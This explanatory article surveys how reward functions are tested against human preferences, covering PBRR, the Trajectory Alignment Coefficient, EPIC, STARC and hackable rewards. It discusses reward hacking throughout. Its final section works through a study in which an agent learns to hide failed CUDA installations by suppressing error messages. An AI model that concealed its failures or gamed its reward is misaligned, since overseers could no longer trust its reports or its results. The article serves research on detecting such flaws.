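| Setting pandemic restrictions | Omits the political cost of lockdowns | Keep strict restrictions even when infections are low |
| Dosing insulin | Puts financial cost ahead of health | Sacrifice the patient's health to save money |
| Merging onto a highway | Rewards average speed instead of short commutes | Block the on-ramp so that highway traffic stays fast |
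| Watering tomatoes in a gridworld | Counts tomatoes that only look watered | Stay at a sprinkler that makes them look watered |

A program, rather than people, generated the preferences from each task's true reward function, with some random error. Each round used 361 comparisons for the highway and tomato tasks, 1,521 for insulin and 6,241 for the pandemic. At ten seconds per comparison, one round of the pandemic task would take a person about 17 hours.

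The researchers compared PBRR with five alternatives. One kept the agent close to the reference policy while it optimised the flawed reward function, without collecting any preferences. Two learned a new reward function from scratch, and two learned a correction by other means. After two corrections, PBRR's agents did better at the true task than all the others in three of the four tasks, and matched the best alternative on the highway task. By the end, PBRR's agents matched or beat every alternative and outperformed the reference policy on all four tasks. These results are averages over only three training runs.

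The tomato task shows why the choice of pairs matters. Residual reward modelling, one of the alternatives to PBRR, compared the agent's trajectories only with each other. The agent passed three tomatoes on its way to the sprinkler, and the preferences favoured trajectories that visited more of those three. Later agents stayed in the same part of the grid and never found the other tomatoes. PBRR instead compared the trips to the sprinkler with trajectories from a reference policy that watered a few tomatoes elsewhere. This lowered the reward for the sprinkler and left the original rewards for the other tomatoes in place.

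The reference policy doesn't have to be good. Replacing it with a randomly initialised one made little difference to the results, so it seems to serve mainly as a contrast with what the agent does.

Unlike the preference comparison test, PBRR has to train a new agent in every round. It is also better at finding overrated trajectories than underrated ones. Once people prefer the agent's trajectories to the reference policy's, those comparisons contain no mismatches to correct. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give a small example where the repair stops at this point, even though the reward function still underrates a better option. They describe a version that sometimes compares other policies to avoid this, but they did not use it in their experiments.

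The search also covers only behavior that agents find during their training time. When the researchers trained new agents on the repaired insulin reward function for much longer than during the repair, the agents' performance on the true task eventually got worse.

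## How can the degree of mismatch be measured?

A single mismatch shows that a reward function is misspecified, but designers often have to choose between several reward functions that all have mismatches. They then need a score for how closely each one matches people's preferences. *Analyzing Reward Functions via Trajectory Alignment* (Muslimani, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024) proposed the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC), which needs only a person's rankings. Other measures compare the reward function with one known to be correct.

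### Counting pairs

To calculate the TAC, a tester takes every pair of trajectories or lotteries that a person has ranked and checks how the reward function ranks the same pair. The score is a standard statistic, Kendall's tau-b:

$$\text{TAC} = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

- $P$ is the number of pairs that the person and the reward function put in the same order.
- $Q$ is the number they put in opposite orders.
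- $X_0$ is the number of pairs where only the reward function has a tie.
- $Y_0$ is the number where only the person has a tie.

Without ties, the denominator is the number of pairs. The score is then 1 if every pair is in the right order, −1 if every pair is reversed, and 0 if half are reversed.

Muslimani and colleagues work through the ten-block drive, which has three trajectories and a lottery with a 10% chance of a crash. The reward function's only likely mistake is to rank the lottery above the parked car. The four items make six pairs, of which five agree with the stakeholders' preferences and one is reversed, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

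That is the same result as getting 83% of the pairs right, expressed on a different scale. On this scale, the ranked traffic rules that matched 80.9% of a crowd's preferences would score about 0.62. EPDMS, which matched 41.4% of one annotator's preferences, would score about −0.17, assuming no ties.

If the reward function gives the lottery and the parked car equal returns, the score becomes 5/√(6 × 5), or about 0.91. The score would be the same if the person thought the two equally good but the reward function gave them different returns. Under the one-way rule for agreed preferences, a person's ties carry no penalty. A tester who wants to apply that rule can leave out pairs the person considers equally good, along with any that stakeholders dispute, because the formula doesn't need a complete ranking.

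The formula is lenient toward reward functions with many ties. A reward function that ties half the pairs and orders the other half correctly scores 0.71. Without ties, it would have to order 85% of the pairs correctly to get the same score.

### Fatal and trivial mismatches

The TAC gives every mismatch the same weight, however serious it is. Suppose a tester ranks 12 drives, which form 66 pairs. In ten drives the car arrives, with slight differences in smoothness, in one it stays parked, and in one it crashes. A reward function whose only mistake is to rank the crash above the parked car scores (65 − 1)/66, or 0.97. This is higher than the score of a function that ranks the crash last but reverses three pairs of almost identical successful drives, which is (63 − 3)/66, or 0.91.

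The score also depends on which trajectories the tester includes. If there is only one successful drive instead of ten, the first reward function gets two of three pairs right and scores 0.33.

Giving serious pairs more weight would help, but the weights can't be derived from a ranking alone. They would have to come from comparisons between lotteries, as indifference points do. A simpler precaution is to list the mismatches next to the score and reject any reward function that gets a life-or-death pair wrong, whatever its score.

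### Does the score help designers?

Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 reinforcement-learning practitioners to choose between pairs of reward functions for the Hungry Thirsty task. Participants saw an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories, with video clips, and made four choices in each of three conditions. A choice was correct if agents trained on the chosen reward function did better at the task than agents trained on the other.

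| What participants saw | Correct choices | Workload (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward functions only | 65% | 3.2 |
| Reward functions and TAC | 93% | 2.0 |
| Reward functions, TAC and a plot of the rankings | 95% | 1.8 |

The researchers generated the ranking from the task's measure of success, the number of steps without hunger, rather than asking a real expert. They then used the same measure to judge the trained agents, so a high TAC meant agreement with the standard that decided which choice was correct. A real expert's ranking would contain errors and might reflect other concerns.

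Most of the choices also had one very bad option. In 11 of the 12 pairs of reward functions, agents trained on the worse one averaged fewer than two steps without hunger, compared with about 30 to 52 for the better one. The two functions in one pair differed only in the reward for being hungry but not thirsty. Agents averaged 32 steps without hunger when that reward was 0, but 1.2 when it was 1.5. The study is good evidence that the score helps people avoid reward functions that fail almost completely, but much weaker evidence that it helps them choose between two that both work.

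Most participants (73%) liked the version with the plot best. One explained that it showed "exactly which trajectories were aligned vs not", which a single score leaves out.

### Tuning a lunar lander

In a later study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave 11 practitioners a harder task. They had to design a reward function for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to land between two flags, by setting eight weights for things such as approaching the pad, tilting, using the engines and crashing. This time the preferences came from a person, one of the authors, who judged 148 pairs of video clips without seeing any numbers. Participants could watch 15 of the pairs.

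Six participants saw the TAC after every change to the weights and five did not. The researchers then trained agents on each participant's final reward function. On average, the agents landed on the pad in 63% of attempts for participants who saw the TAC and 20% for those who did not. Participants who saw the TAC also reported a lower workload (2.8 compared with 4.1 on a seven-point scale).

Both groups saw the returns of both trajectories in every pair, so even the control group could carry out the preference comparison test by reading the numbers. The summary score was the only difference between the groups, so the study measures the benefit of summarising the comparisons but not the benefit of making them.

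The individual results show how little data there is:

| Group | TAC of final reward function | Landing success |
|---|---|---|
| With score | 0.81 | 99% |
| With score | 0.76 | 100% |
| With score | 0.75 | 60% |
| With score | 0.73 | 17% |
| With score | 0.62 | 100% |
| With score | 0.42 | 0% |
| Without score | 0.68 | 0% |
| Without score | 0.64 | 99% |
| Without score | 0.61 | 0% |
| Without score | 0.41 | 0% |
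| Without score | 0.24 | 0% |

The control group's 20% comes entirely from one person. The difference between the groups is statistically significant (p = 0.04), but if one of the two participants who reached 100% had scored 0% instead, the p-value would be about 0.12. The earlier study was no larger, but each participant tried all three conditions, so differences in skill between people mattered less.

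The table also shows that the TAC predicts success only loosely. A reward function with a score of 0.68 never produced a landing on the pad, while one with 0.62 always did. The participant whose reward function scored 0.73 had given 1,000 points for a safe landing and nothing for anything else. That function gives an agent no reason to choose the pad over the ground beside it, and it scores all failed landings equally.

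Designers can also use the TAC to decide which reward functions to train on. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, a language model wrote ten reward functions per round, and the system trained agents only on the five with the highest TAC scores. But the TAC needed about 100 preferences to be a useful predictor, and the system collected only ten per round for at most four rounds. The researchers concluded that the filter had probably not helped much.

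### Turning the score into a training objective

Even with the score, participants in the Lunar Lander study changed their weights 44 times on average. Muslimani and colleagues therefore developed Soft-TAC, which lets a computer learn the weights. An algorithm can't easily optimise the TAC itself, because the score changes only when a pair switches order. Most small changes to the weights have no effect on it, so the algorithm can't tell which direction is better. Soft-TAC replaces the count with a smooth function:

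$$\text{Soft-TAC} = \text{mean}\Big[\,y \tanh\big(\alpha\,(G(\tau_1) - G(\tau_2))\big)\Big]$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the person prefers $\tau_1$ and −1 if they prefer $\tau_2$. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so if the returns are far apart, a pair in the right order contributes nearly 1 and a reversed pair contributes nearly −1. A larger $\alpha$ makes the rise steeper, and as $\alpha$ grows towards infinity, Soft-TAC becomes the ordinary TAC, provided there are no ties. Training minimises 1 minus Soft-TAC.

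The researchers proved two guarantees for this limit. If the preference labels are all correct, the reward functions with the best Soft-TAC are exactly those that match every preference. If some labels are wrong, the best reward function is still the one that would be best with correct labels, as long as each pair's label has less than a 50% chance of being wrong. Both results assume that at least one of the available reward functions matches all the correct preferences. The second also concerns the average over the whole population of possible comparisons, not a small sample.

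The experiments used $\alpha = 1$. Multiplying all rewards by 100 has the same effect as raising $\alpha$ from 1 to 100, so training can move towards the limit by increasing the weights, up to any cap on them. The guarantees describe the best solution but don't show that training will find it. At the limit, the smooth slope that training relies on disappears.

Soft-TAC differs from the usual Bradley–Terry loss, also called cross-entropy, mainly on pairs that the reward function gets badly wrong. If the worse trajectory's return is $d$ points too high, the strength of the correction is

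$$\text{cross-entropy: } \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}} \qquad\qquad \text{Soft-TAC } (\alpha = 1)\text{: } 1 - \tanh^2(d)$$

For an error of ten points, the first is almost 1 and the second is less than a hundred-millionth, so Soft-TAC in effect stops correcting the pair. This is useful if the label is a mistake, since one bad label can't keep moving the weights in the wrong direction. But a large error can also be the most serious fault in the reward function. CARLA's original reward function scores the halfway crash 501 points above the parked car. If training started from that function without rescaling the returns, Soft-TAC would in effect not correct this pair, while cross-entropy would keep correcting it.

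Muslimani and colleagues compared the two methods on four tasks:

| Task and measure | Soft-TAC | Cross-entropy | Standard reward function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander, landings on the pad | 70% | 50% | 100% |
| Hopper (hopping robot), final return | 1,011 | 991 | 2,540 |
| Reacher (robot arm), final return | −23.3 | −30.6 | −3.5 |
| Gran Turismo 7, lap time in seconds | 270.7 | 277.7 | 276.0 |

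Soft-TAC did better in every row, but the difference is statistically significant only for Gran Turismo. In the other three tasks, both methods fell well short of the standard reward function.

The Gran Turismo result is narrow because the algorithm learned only the weight for progress along the track, with the other weights fixed, and the 1,429 preferences came from lap times rather than from people. Training with cross-entropy gave a weight of 0.5 and training with Soft-TAC gave 7.0, compared with the standard 1.0. Some of the preferences did not fit the reward function. Under cross-entropy, their corrections to the weight cancelled out those from the preferences that did fit. Under Soft-TAC, the preferences that did not fit had little effect, so the weight kept rising.

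The researchers also used 118 preferences to teach the agent an aggressive or a timid driving style, this time by learning the weights for overtaking and collisions. With Soft-TAC, the aggressive agents collided more, left the track more often and finished in better positions than the timid ones. The preferences for aggressive driving had reduced the collision penalty to almost nothing. A high score here means the reward function matches the preferences it was given, even though those preferences favoured a style most road users would not want.

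### What can still serve as an independent test?

If a reward function was fitted to a set of preferences, a high TAC on those preferences shows mainly that the fitting worked. The same is true of tuning by hand. Participants in the Lunar Lander study could keep changing the weights until the TAC rose, so the independent evidence was how often the trained agents landed on the pad.

Testers can hold back some preferences for testing, but should choose them by whole trajectory instead of by random pair. If a person prefers A to B and B to C, the preference for A over C follows from the other two. In the Reacher experiment, the researchers turned about 159 ratings per person into an average of 9,900 pairs. A random split of those pairs would put the same trajectories in both sets.

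Information about the test data can also leak into training indirectly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested EARS, their method for learning reward functions from imagined trajectories, by calculating the TAC on 500 real ones. In one experiment, EARS learned from the preferences of a simulated person, which was a model the researchers had fitted to the correct ranking of the same 500 trajectories. Information about that ranking could therefore reach EARS through the preferences, even though EARS wasn't trained on the trajectories themselves. The experiments that used a language model's preferences instead avoid this problem.

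As Skalse, Motwani and colleagues point out in *STARC* (2023), even a clean set of held-back trajectories can't show whether the reward function correctly scores the new behaviour that training on it produces. The most informative fresh test therefore has people judge trajectories from the newly trained agent.

### Distances from a known reward function

On benchmarks, researchers often know the correct reward function and can use it in place of a person to calculate the TAC. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did this for reward functions that a language model had written from very detailed descriptions of the correct ones. The average score was 1.00 for one traffic objective but −0.14 for one pandemic objective, meaning that more pairs were ordered wrongly than correctly. Scores for learned reward functions also vary widely. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani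 and Taylor, 2026) reports scores from 0.02 to 0.88 for five methods on a simulated running robot.

Other measures compare the rewards for individual steps instead of the order of trajectories. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced one called EPIC. It begins by converting both reward functions to a standard form:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

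The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random. The added terms cancel any potential-based shaping, so a reward function and its shaped copy have the same standard form. EPIC then calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the two sets of standardised rewards over a broad sample of steps, and converts it to a distance:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for equivalent reward functions and 1 for opposite ones. Unlike the TAC, it depends on the size of rewards, so raising a crash penalty from 50 to 50,000 can change the distance even if the ranking of trajectories stays the same.

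Gleave and colleagues also proved a limit on the harm from using the wrong reward function. If an agent follows the best policy for reward function $B$ instead of the best one for $A$, the return it loses under $A$ is at most

$$\frac{16K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2\,D}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\lVert R_A\rVert_2$ measures the typical size of $A$'s rewards, and $K$ is larger if the sample under-represents steps that the two policies take. The guarantee is loose. If every reward is 1 or −1, the formula allows a loss of at least $8D$ times the largest possible gap in return between two policies. A distance above 1/8 therefore guarantees nothing, even with an ideal sample.

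EPIC ignores how the environment works, so it can count differences on steps that could never happen. A later measure, DARD, reduces this problem by using the environment's dynamics, but Skalse and colleagues show that impossible steps can still affect it. They propose a family of measures called STARC, which give a distance of zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. A small STARC distance guarantees a small worst-case loss, relative to the range of possible returns, and a large distance guarantees that some choice of policies leads to a large loss.

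STARC ignores differences in reward that average out over random outcomes. Suppose a landing manoeuvre works half the time. One reward function gives 10 if it works and 0 if it fails, while another gives 5 either way. The expected reward is the same, so the two functions rank all policies identically and their STARC distance is zero. But only the first ranks a successful landing above a failed one. A reward function can therefore have a STARC distance of zero from the correct one and still fail a preference comparison between two individual trajectories.

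Skalse and colleagues checked how well each measure tracked the return that agents would lose, using 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a comparable version of STARC. Larger environments are harder because STARC has to be estimated from samples. In Reacher, the estimated distance between a reward function and its shaped copy was 0.90, although the true distance is zero. The estimate for an exactly opposite reward function was 1.71. The estimates ranked the two pairs correctly, but their values alone would have been misleading.

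All three measures need a correct reward function for comparison, which Gleave and colleagues acknowledge is rarely available outside benchmarks. They suggest comparing learned reward functions with each other instead, and placing more trust in large groups that agree. But reward functions learned from the same flawed data could agree because they share its errors. A designer who had the correct reward function could use it directly, so these measures are more useful for comparing methods of reward design than for checking a new reward function.

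## What does passing the test prove?

One failed comparison proves that the reward function conflicts with the stakeholders' agreed preferences, however many other pairs it ranks correctly. A pass shows only that it ranks that one pair correctly. For example, the two driving reward functions that passed still accepted far more risk than people do.

Passing more comparisons gives only limited extra assurance. Suppose a reward function passes 100 comparisons, and someone then adds a reward of 1,000,000 for driving into a river. If no car in the 200 trajectories enters a river, all the returns stay the same and the new function passes too. An agent that learned to maximise it would drive into a river. The test would also miss a reward added to any other step that the trajectories leave out, and in a realistic task they leave out nearly all steps.

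A short test can prove more if the tester assumes that the reward function is a weighted sum of known quantities, as in the driver's test that Brown and colleagues designed. But they list as an open issue whether the person and the robot share those quantities.

### A gridworld that rewards going nowhere

In Knox's gridworld, where each step towards the goal earns 1 and any other step earns 0, a badly flawed reward function can pass an obvious test. Suppose the agent starts four cells away and should reach the goal as quickly as possible:

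| Trajectory | Return |
|---|---|
| Straight to the goal in 4 steps | 4 |
| To the goal in 6 steps, including one step back | 5 |
| Standing still for 20 steps | 0 |
| Back and forth for 20 steps | 10 |

A tester who copies the driving example would compare reaching the goal, which scores 4, with standing still, which scores 0, and the reward function would pass. But going back and forth scores 10, and with no time limit, the best policy never reaches the goal.

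The agent loses no reward when it steps back, and it earns another point when it steps forward again. A trip with $k$ steps back takes $4 + 2k$ steps and has a return of $4 + k$. The reward function therefore ranks every successful trip above standing still, as it should, but it also ranks every slower trip above every faster one. The tester would learn no more from comparing a hundred successful trips with standing still than from comparing one, but would find the fault by comparing two successful trips of different lengths.

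Knox also lists as misaligned a variant that gives 0 for a step towards the goal and −1 for any other step. The variant is hard to fault in this grid, where a trip with $k$ steps back has a return of $-k$, so faster trips rank higher. Knox objects that someone might move the goal. The rewards would still lead the agent to the old cell. A reward of −1 for every step until the agent reaches the goal doesn't have this problem. The variant could therefore pass every comparison between successful trips in the original grid and still fail when the goal moves.

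### Outcomes that the reward function leaves out

Leaving an outcome out of a reward function gives it no weight. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* treats such an omission as a warning sign rather than proof of a fault.

The test can't reveal that a reward function omits an outcome unless some pair of trajectories differs in that outcome, and even that may not be enough. Suppose a reward function counts only progress, and a smooth drive covers ten blocks while a jerky one covers eight. Everyone prefers the smooth drive, and it has the higher return, but only because it went farther. The test would reveal the omission only if the jerky drive went at least as far and everyone still preferred the smooth one.

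Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, use a cleaning robot to show how much omissions matter. The owner wants a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen, and values each room equally. The robot's reward function gives 1 for a clean attic and ignores the other two rooms. The eight possible combinations of clean rooms form 28 pairs, and the owner has a preference in 22 of them. The reward function ranks 11 of those 22 correctly, ties ten and reverses one by ranking a clean attic alone above a clean bedroom and kitchen. If a tester compares only pairs in which the attic alone differs, the reward function passes every time.

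If the reward function counts the attic and the bedroom and ignores only the kitchen, it no longer reverses any pair, although it still has ties. A coarse reward can be harmless in the same way. Suppose the kitchen is really worth 2 and the other two rooms are worth 1 and 1.5, but the robot gets 1 for each room. This reverses no pair, but if the kitchen were worth 3, the robot would wrongly rank the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone. As a rule of thumb, Skalse and colleagues suggest that a designer can leave out details if all of them together matter less than any one that stays in.

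### Why some reversal almost always remains

The robot that ignores only the kitchen never ranks two definite outcomes in the wrong order, but it can misrank options that involve chance. Cleaning the attic and kitchen is worth 2 to the owner and 1 under the reward function. A gamble with a 60% chance of cleaning the attic and bedroom and a 40% chance of cleaning nothing is worth 1.2 by both measures. The reward function therefore ranks the gamble higher, although the owner prefers the certain outcome.

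Skalse and colleagues proved that, in any environment with finitely many states and actions, two reward functions either rank all policies in exactly the same order or rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. The result applies when all policies are considered, including those that choose actions at random, and neither reward function gives every policy the same expected return. They call two reward functions "hackable" if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, because improving a policy by one measure can then make it worse by the other.

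The proof is geometric. For each policy, list how often it takes each action in each state on average, with later visits discounted. Call these visit counts $F^{\pi}(s,a)$. The expected return is their sum, weighted by the rewards:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} F^{\pi}(s,a)\,R(s,a)$$

Each policy is then a point in space, and the reward function is an arrow pointing in the direction that raises expected return fastest. All points with the same expected return lie on a flat surface at right angles to the arrow. A second reward function has its own arrow and its own flat surface through the same point. If the two surfaces differ, they cross and leave a wedge above one and below the other, where any policy is better than the original policy under one reward function and worse under the other. Small changes to a policy's action probabilities can move its point in any direction open to policies, including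 into the wedge. The wedge disappears only if the two surfaces coincide and both returns rise on the same side, in which case the two reward functions rank policies identically.

In the driving example, suppose the true returns for arriving, staying parked and crashing are 10, 0 and −990, while the reward function gives 10, 0 and −50. Take any policy with some chance of each outcome and shift probability from staying parked to the other two. This raises the expected return under the reward function if it adds more than five arrivals for each extra crash, but it raises the true expected return only if it adds more than 99. The wedge therefore contains every shift that adds between five and 99 arrivals per extra crash.

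Ignoring bad policies doesn't remove the problem. The theorem applies to any set containing a policy that gives every action a nonzero probability, along with every small variation on that policy. This includes the set of all policies whose expected return is within a fixed distance of the best, however small that distance, and the set of all nearly deterministic policies.

With a finite set of policies, however, every reward function has another that ranks the policies differently without reversing any pair, because one ties policies that the other ranks. The cleaning robot that ignores the kitchen is an example, as long as it can't choose at random. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small error in this result, which fails if all the policies' visit counts lie on a single line. Two reward functions can then only agree completely or disagree completely, unless one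 of them ties all the policies.

The same paper extends the argument to simulators. If an agent learns in a simulator that works differently from the real environment, even a perfect reward function will almost always rank some pair of policies in one order in the simulator and the opposite order in reality. So the trained agent can still turn out badly when the reward function passes the test correctly.

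The theorem compares a reward function with a complete ranking of policies. Agreed preferences are usually incomplete, so a reward function can satisfy all of them and still contain reversals relative to each stakeholder's own ranking. Those reversals occur in pairs of policies where stakeholders disagree or have no preference.

### Which reversals matter?

By this standard, almost every reward function ever written is hackable. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the standard "clearly too restrictive" for that reason and argues that a useful definition should separate reasonable approximations from reward functions unrelated to the true goal.

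Skalse and colleagues largely concede this. Their definition is symmetrical, so it also counts behaviour that is excellent by the true measure but has a low return under the reward function. Training is unlikely to find such behaviour, so it rarely matters that the reward function underrates it. Their example is an agent that is learning to wash dishes and might, in principle, solve climate change instead. They do worry about such behaviour when it is simple, because an agent might learn it early and perform well enough that people trust the reward function, then get worse as training continues. This pattern has appeared in several experiments, where true performance rose at first and then suddenly collapsed while the measured reward kept rising.

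Finding a reversal also doesn't show how large the true loss would be. In the driving example, the crash has a true return of −990, but the reward function gives it −50. In the worst reversal, the reward function ranks a policy that crashes one time in six level with staying parked, or just above it, and the true loss is about 157 points. If the reward function gives the crash −989 instead, there is still a reversal, but the loss is at most about 0.01 points. Both reward functions are "hackable", but only the first is dangerous. Skalse and colleagues suggest that later work could reflect this by ignoring pairs of policies whose true values are nearly equal, or by weighting reversals by how likely training is to encounter them.

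Experiments also suggest that many flawed reward functions do no visible harm. In a study that Skalse and colleagues cite, researchers deliberately built imperfect reward functions for nine settings, and training led to reward hacking in five of them.

Someone who cares only about the best policy could go further and ignore every reversal below the top. If the best available car crashes once in 1,000 trips, crash returns of −50 and −990 both imply that it should drive, so a fully trained agent would behave the same under either. But if the car crashes once in 20 trips, −50 implies driving and −990 implies staying parked. Lower rankings also matter because training sometimes can't find the best policy, which is why *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares rankings of all policies.

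The ranking of all policies is therefore the better standard, but we shouldn't expect a perfect match. A reversal matters if an agent could plausibly learn the overrated behaviour and that behaviour is much worse than the alternative. Passing the test on such pairs is better evidence that the reward function is sound than passing it on many random pairs.

### How a small error can ruin the best policy

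A reward function can be nearly right on average and still lead to behaviour that is far from right. Suppose a reward function scores every drive correctly except those in which the car circles a certain car park, which it overrates by 1,000 points. If the car does this in one test drive in 100,000, the average error is 0.01 points. But an agent trained on this reward function may learn to circle the car park on every drive, which would raise the average error to 1,000 points.

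The numerical size of an error can mislead too. In the paper that introduced STARC, Skalse and colleagues point out that if all rewards are tiny, a reward function and its exact opposite are numerically very close, even though they rank all policies in opposite orders.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, constructed a three-state example in which a small reward for the wrong thing leads to the worst possible behaviour. The agent moves between a waiting state, a halfway state and a goal:

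- In the waiting state, the reward is 0. If the agent tries to leave, it has only a small chance of reaching the halfway state at each step.
- In the halfway state, the reward is −1. The agent can stay there or move to the goal.
- At the goal, the reward is large. The agent then returns to the waiting state.

The task never ends, and the aim is to maximise the average reward per step. Suppose the goal is worth 100 and the chance of leaving the waiting state is 1 in 100 on each step. The best policy is to keep moving. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average, 100 of them spent waiting, and earns 100 − 1 = 99, or about 0.97 per step.

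Suppose the designer wants to encourage progress and changes the reward in the halfway state from −1 to 1, which is small compared with 100. A full cycle now earns 101 in 102 steps, or about 0.99 per step, but staying in the halfway state forever earns 1 per step. The best policy under the new reward function is therefore to stop halfway and never reach the goal. Its true average reward is −1, the lowest any policy can get.

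A preference comparison could catch this, but only if the trajectories are long enough. Suppose both begin in the halfway state. One moves to the goal and spends the remaining steps waiting, while the other stays put:

| Trajectory | True return | Flawed return |
|---|---|---|
| Goal, then waiting (3 steps) | 99 | 101 |
| Staying halfway (3 steps) | −3 | 3 |
| Goal, then waiting (102 steps) | 99 | 101 |
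| Staying halfway (102 steps) | −102 | 102 |

The flawed reward function passes with three steps, and it would keep passing up to 100. It fails at 102.

Geometrically, when the agent can visit the goal only very rarely, the region of possible policies is almost flat, and a slight tilt of the reward arrow can make a different corner the best one. Marklund and colleagues proved that this can happen with any fixed amount of confusion between means and ends, however slight, if the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to revisit.

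The error is small only compared with the reward at the goal. Because the agent can reach the goal so rarely, every policy's long-run average lies between −1 and 0.97. Raising the halfway reward by 2 raises the average for staying there by 2, which is more than the whole range. The example therefore doesn't contradict STARC's guarantee, which measures losses relative to the range of possible returns.

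Reward functions learned from people's choices are prone to the same error. When people compare short clips, they may favour the one that ends in a more promising position, even if nothing good has happened yet. A learning method based on the assumption that they judged only what the clip showed will count that promise as reward. Marklund and colleagues proved that when each clip shows a single step and people judge in this way, the learned reward for a state equals its long-term value plus a constant. In the three-state example, this learned reward again produces the worst policy. If the test also uses short clips instead of complete trajectories, a reward function that rewards promising positions may match every answer.

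Something similar happened in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the agent has to climb a ladder to get a key. The learned reward function rewarded the agent for being at the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed there indefinitely. It could collect the reward for completing the level only once, because completing the level ended the game.

The theorem covers only the three-state environment, and Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of confusing means with ends is probably too narrow to fit real cases exactly. They expect the problem wherever the most rewarding states are hard to revisit and the agent can linger in a state that leads to them but is itself worth little. A designer can check for both conditions. Many useful tasks meet the first because they end when the agent succeeds.

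### Mismatches that no reward function can repair

When a reward function fails the comparison, sometimes no adjustment to the rewards will make it pass. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that there are rankings of trajectories, rankings of policies and sets of acceptable policies that no Markov reward function can express. "Markov" means that each reward depends only on the latest step.

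The passengers who don't want their car to weave between the left and right lanes have such a preference. If the state doesn't record the previous lane, the returns of the four possible two-block drives satisfy

$$G(\text{LL}) + G(\text{RR}) = G(\text{LR}) + G(\text{RL})$$

because each side contains the same four rewards. Each good drive should beat each bad one, which makes four comparisons, and no choice of rewards can pass more than two. Changing the discount factor doesn't help, since it affects both sides equally. A robot in a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is, poses a similar problem.

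These cases also arise outside contrived examples. Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, reward functions could not express some of the sets. The share that reward functions could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Real preferences aren't random, though, so these results don't show how often designers will run into the problem.

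Designers can use linear programming to search for a reward function that satisfies all the agreed preferences at once. Abel and colleagues showed that this search takes a manageable amount of time and either finds such a function or establishes that none exists. If none exists, further tuning of the reward values won't help, and the designer has to change what the state records.

Using several environments can create the same difficulty. Abel and colleagues proved that there can be a reward function that expresses a task in each of two environments, but no single one that expresses it in both. So a designer who repairs the reward function for one city may find that the repair doesn't work in another, unless the state also records something that distinguishes the two cities.

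Another option is to replace the Markov reward function with something more flexible. Subramani and colleagues compared it with 16 alternatives. One of these, the reward machine, keeps a simple record of what has happened so far and changes the rewards accordingly, so it can express the lane preference. But it can't express everything either, and the most expressive alternatives are probably too hard to optimise in general.

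Some preferences can't be captured by averaging the scores of single trajectories, even if each score can depend on the whole trajectory. Subramani and colleagues give the example of wanting an outcome to have at least a certain probability, with no preference for a higher one. Suppose everyone agrees that a taxi must complete at least 99.99% of its trips without a collision, and that among taxis that meet this standard, the faster one is better. They then prefer a slow taxi at 99.99% to a fast one at 99.985%, but a fast taxi at 99.99% to a slow one at 99.998%. If a collision lowers the score equally for both taxis, the first preference requires 0.005 percentage points of safety to raise the average score more than the time saved does, while the second requires 0.008 points to raise it less. No scores can satisfy both, so the designer would have to enforce the safety standard separately and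 use the reward function only to choose among taxis that meet it.

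## Can everyone agree and still be wrong?

A failed comparison counts against a reward function only if the agreed preference is sound. People can all make the same mistake, for instance after reading the same misleading record. The test can then give a *false alarm*, where a good reward function fails because it contradicts the mistaken preference, or a *false pass*, where a bad one passes because it shares the mistake. False alarms are the main worry for reward functions written by hand, while false passes are more of a worry for reward models, which learn from people's judgements and so tend to learn the same mistakes.

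### Facts that nobody saw

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, studied what happens when people judge an agent without seeing everything it did. In their model, a person sees only a record $o$ of a trajectory, such as a log file. The person gives a probability $B(\tau \mid o)$ to each trajectory $\tau$ that could have produced the record, and judges the record by its expected return:

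$$G_{\text{obs}}(o) = \sum_{\tau} B(\tau \mid o)\, G(\tau)$$

In one example, an agent has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, a software package that needs the driver. The driver is worth 1 point and CUDA 10, while a failed attempt at CUDA costs 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, and hiding a failure costs another point. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the person can't tell whether the agent never tried to install it or failed and hid the error. Suppose the person considers these equally likely:

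| What the agent did after installing the driver | What the log shows about CUDA | True return | Apparent return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed CUDA | Success | 11 | 11 |
| Stopped | Nothing | 1 | −2 |
| Failed and logged the error | Error | −4 | −4 |
| Failed and hid the error | Nothing | −5 | −2 |

The person prefers the hidden failure to the logged one, even though it is worse by their own values. A reward function with the true returns would therefore fail this comparison, which would be a false alarm. A reward function with the apparent returns would pass, and a reward model trained on such judgements learns those apparent returns. If CUDA installs successfully half the time, hiding errors has an apparent expected return of 4.5, against 3.5 for logging them. An agent trained on the reward model therefore learns to hide its failures, although the true expected return of hiding them is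 only 3. Logging would look better only if the person were more than 83% sure that a silent log conceals a failure.

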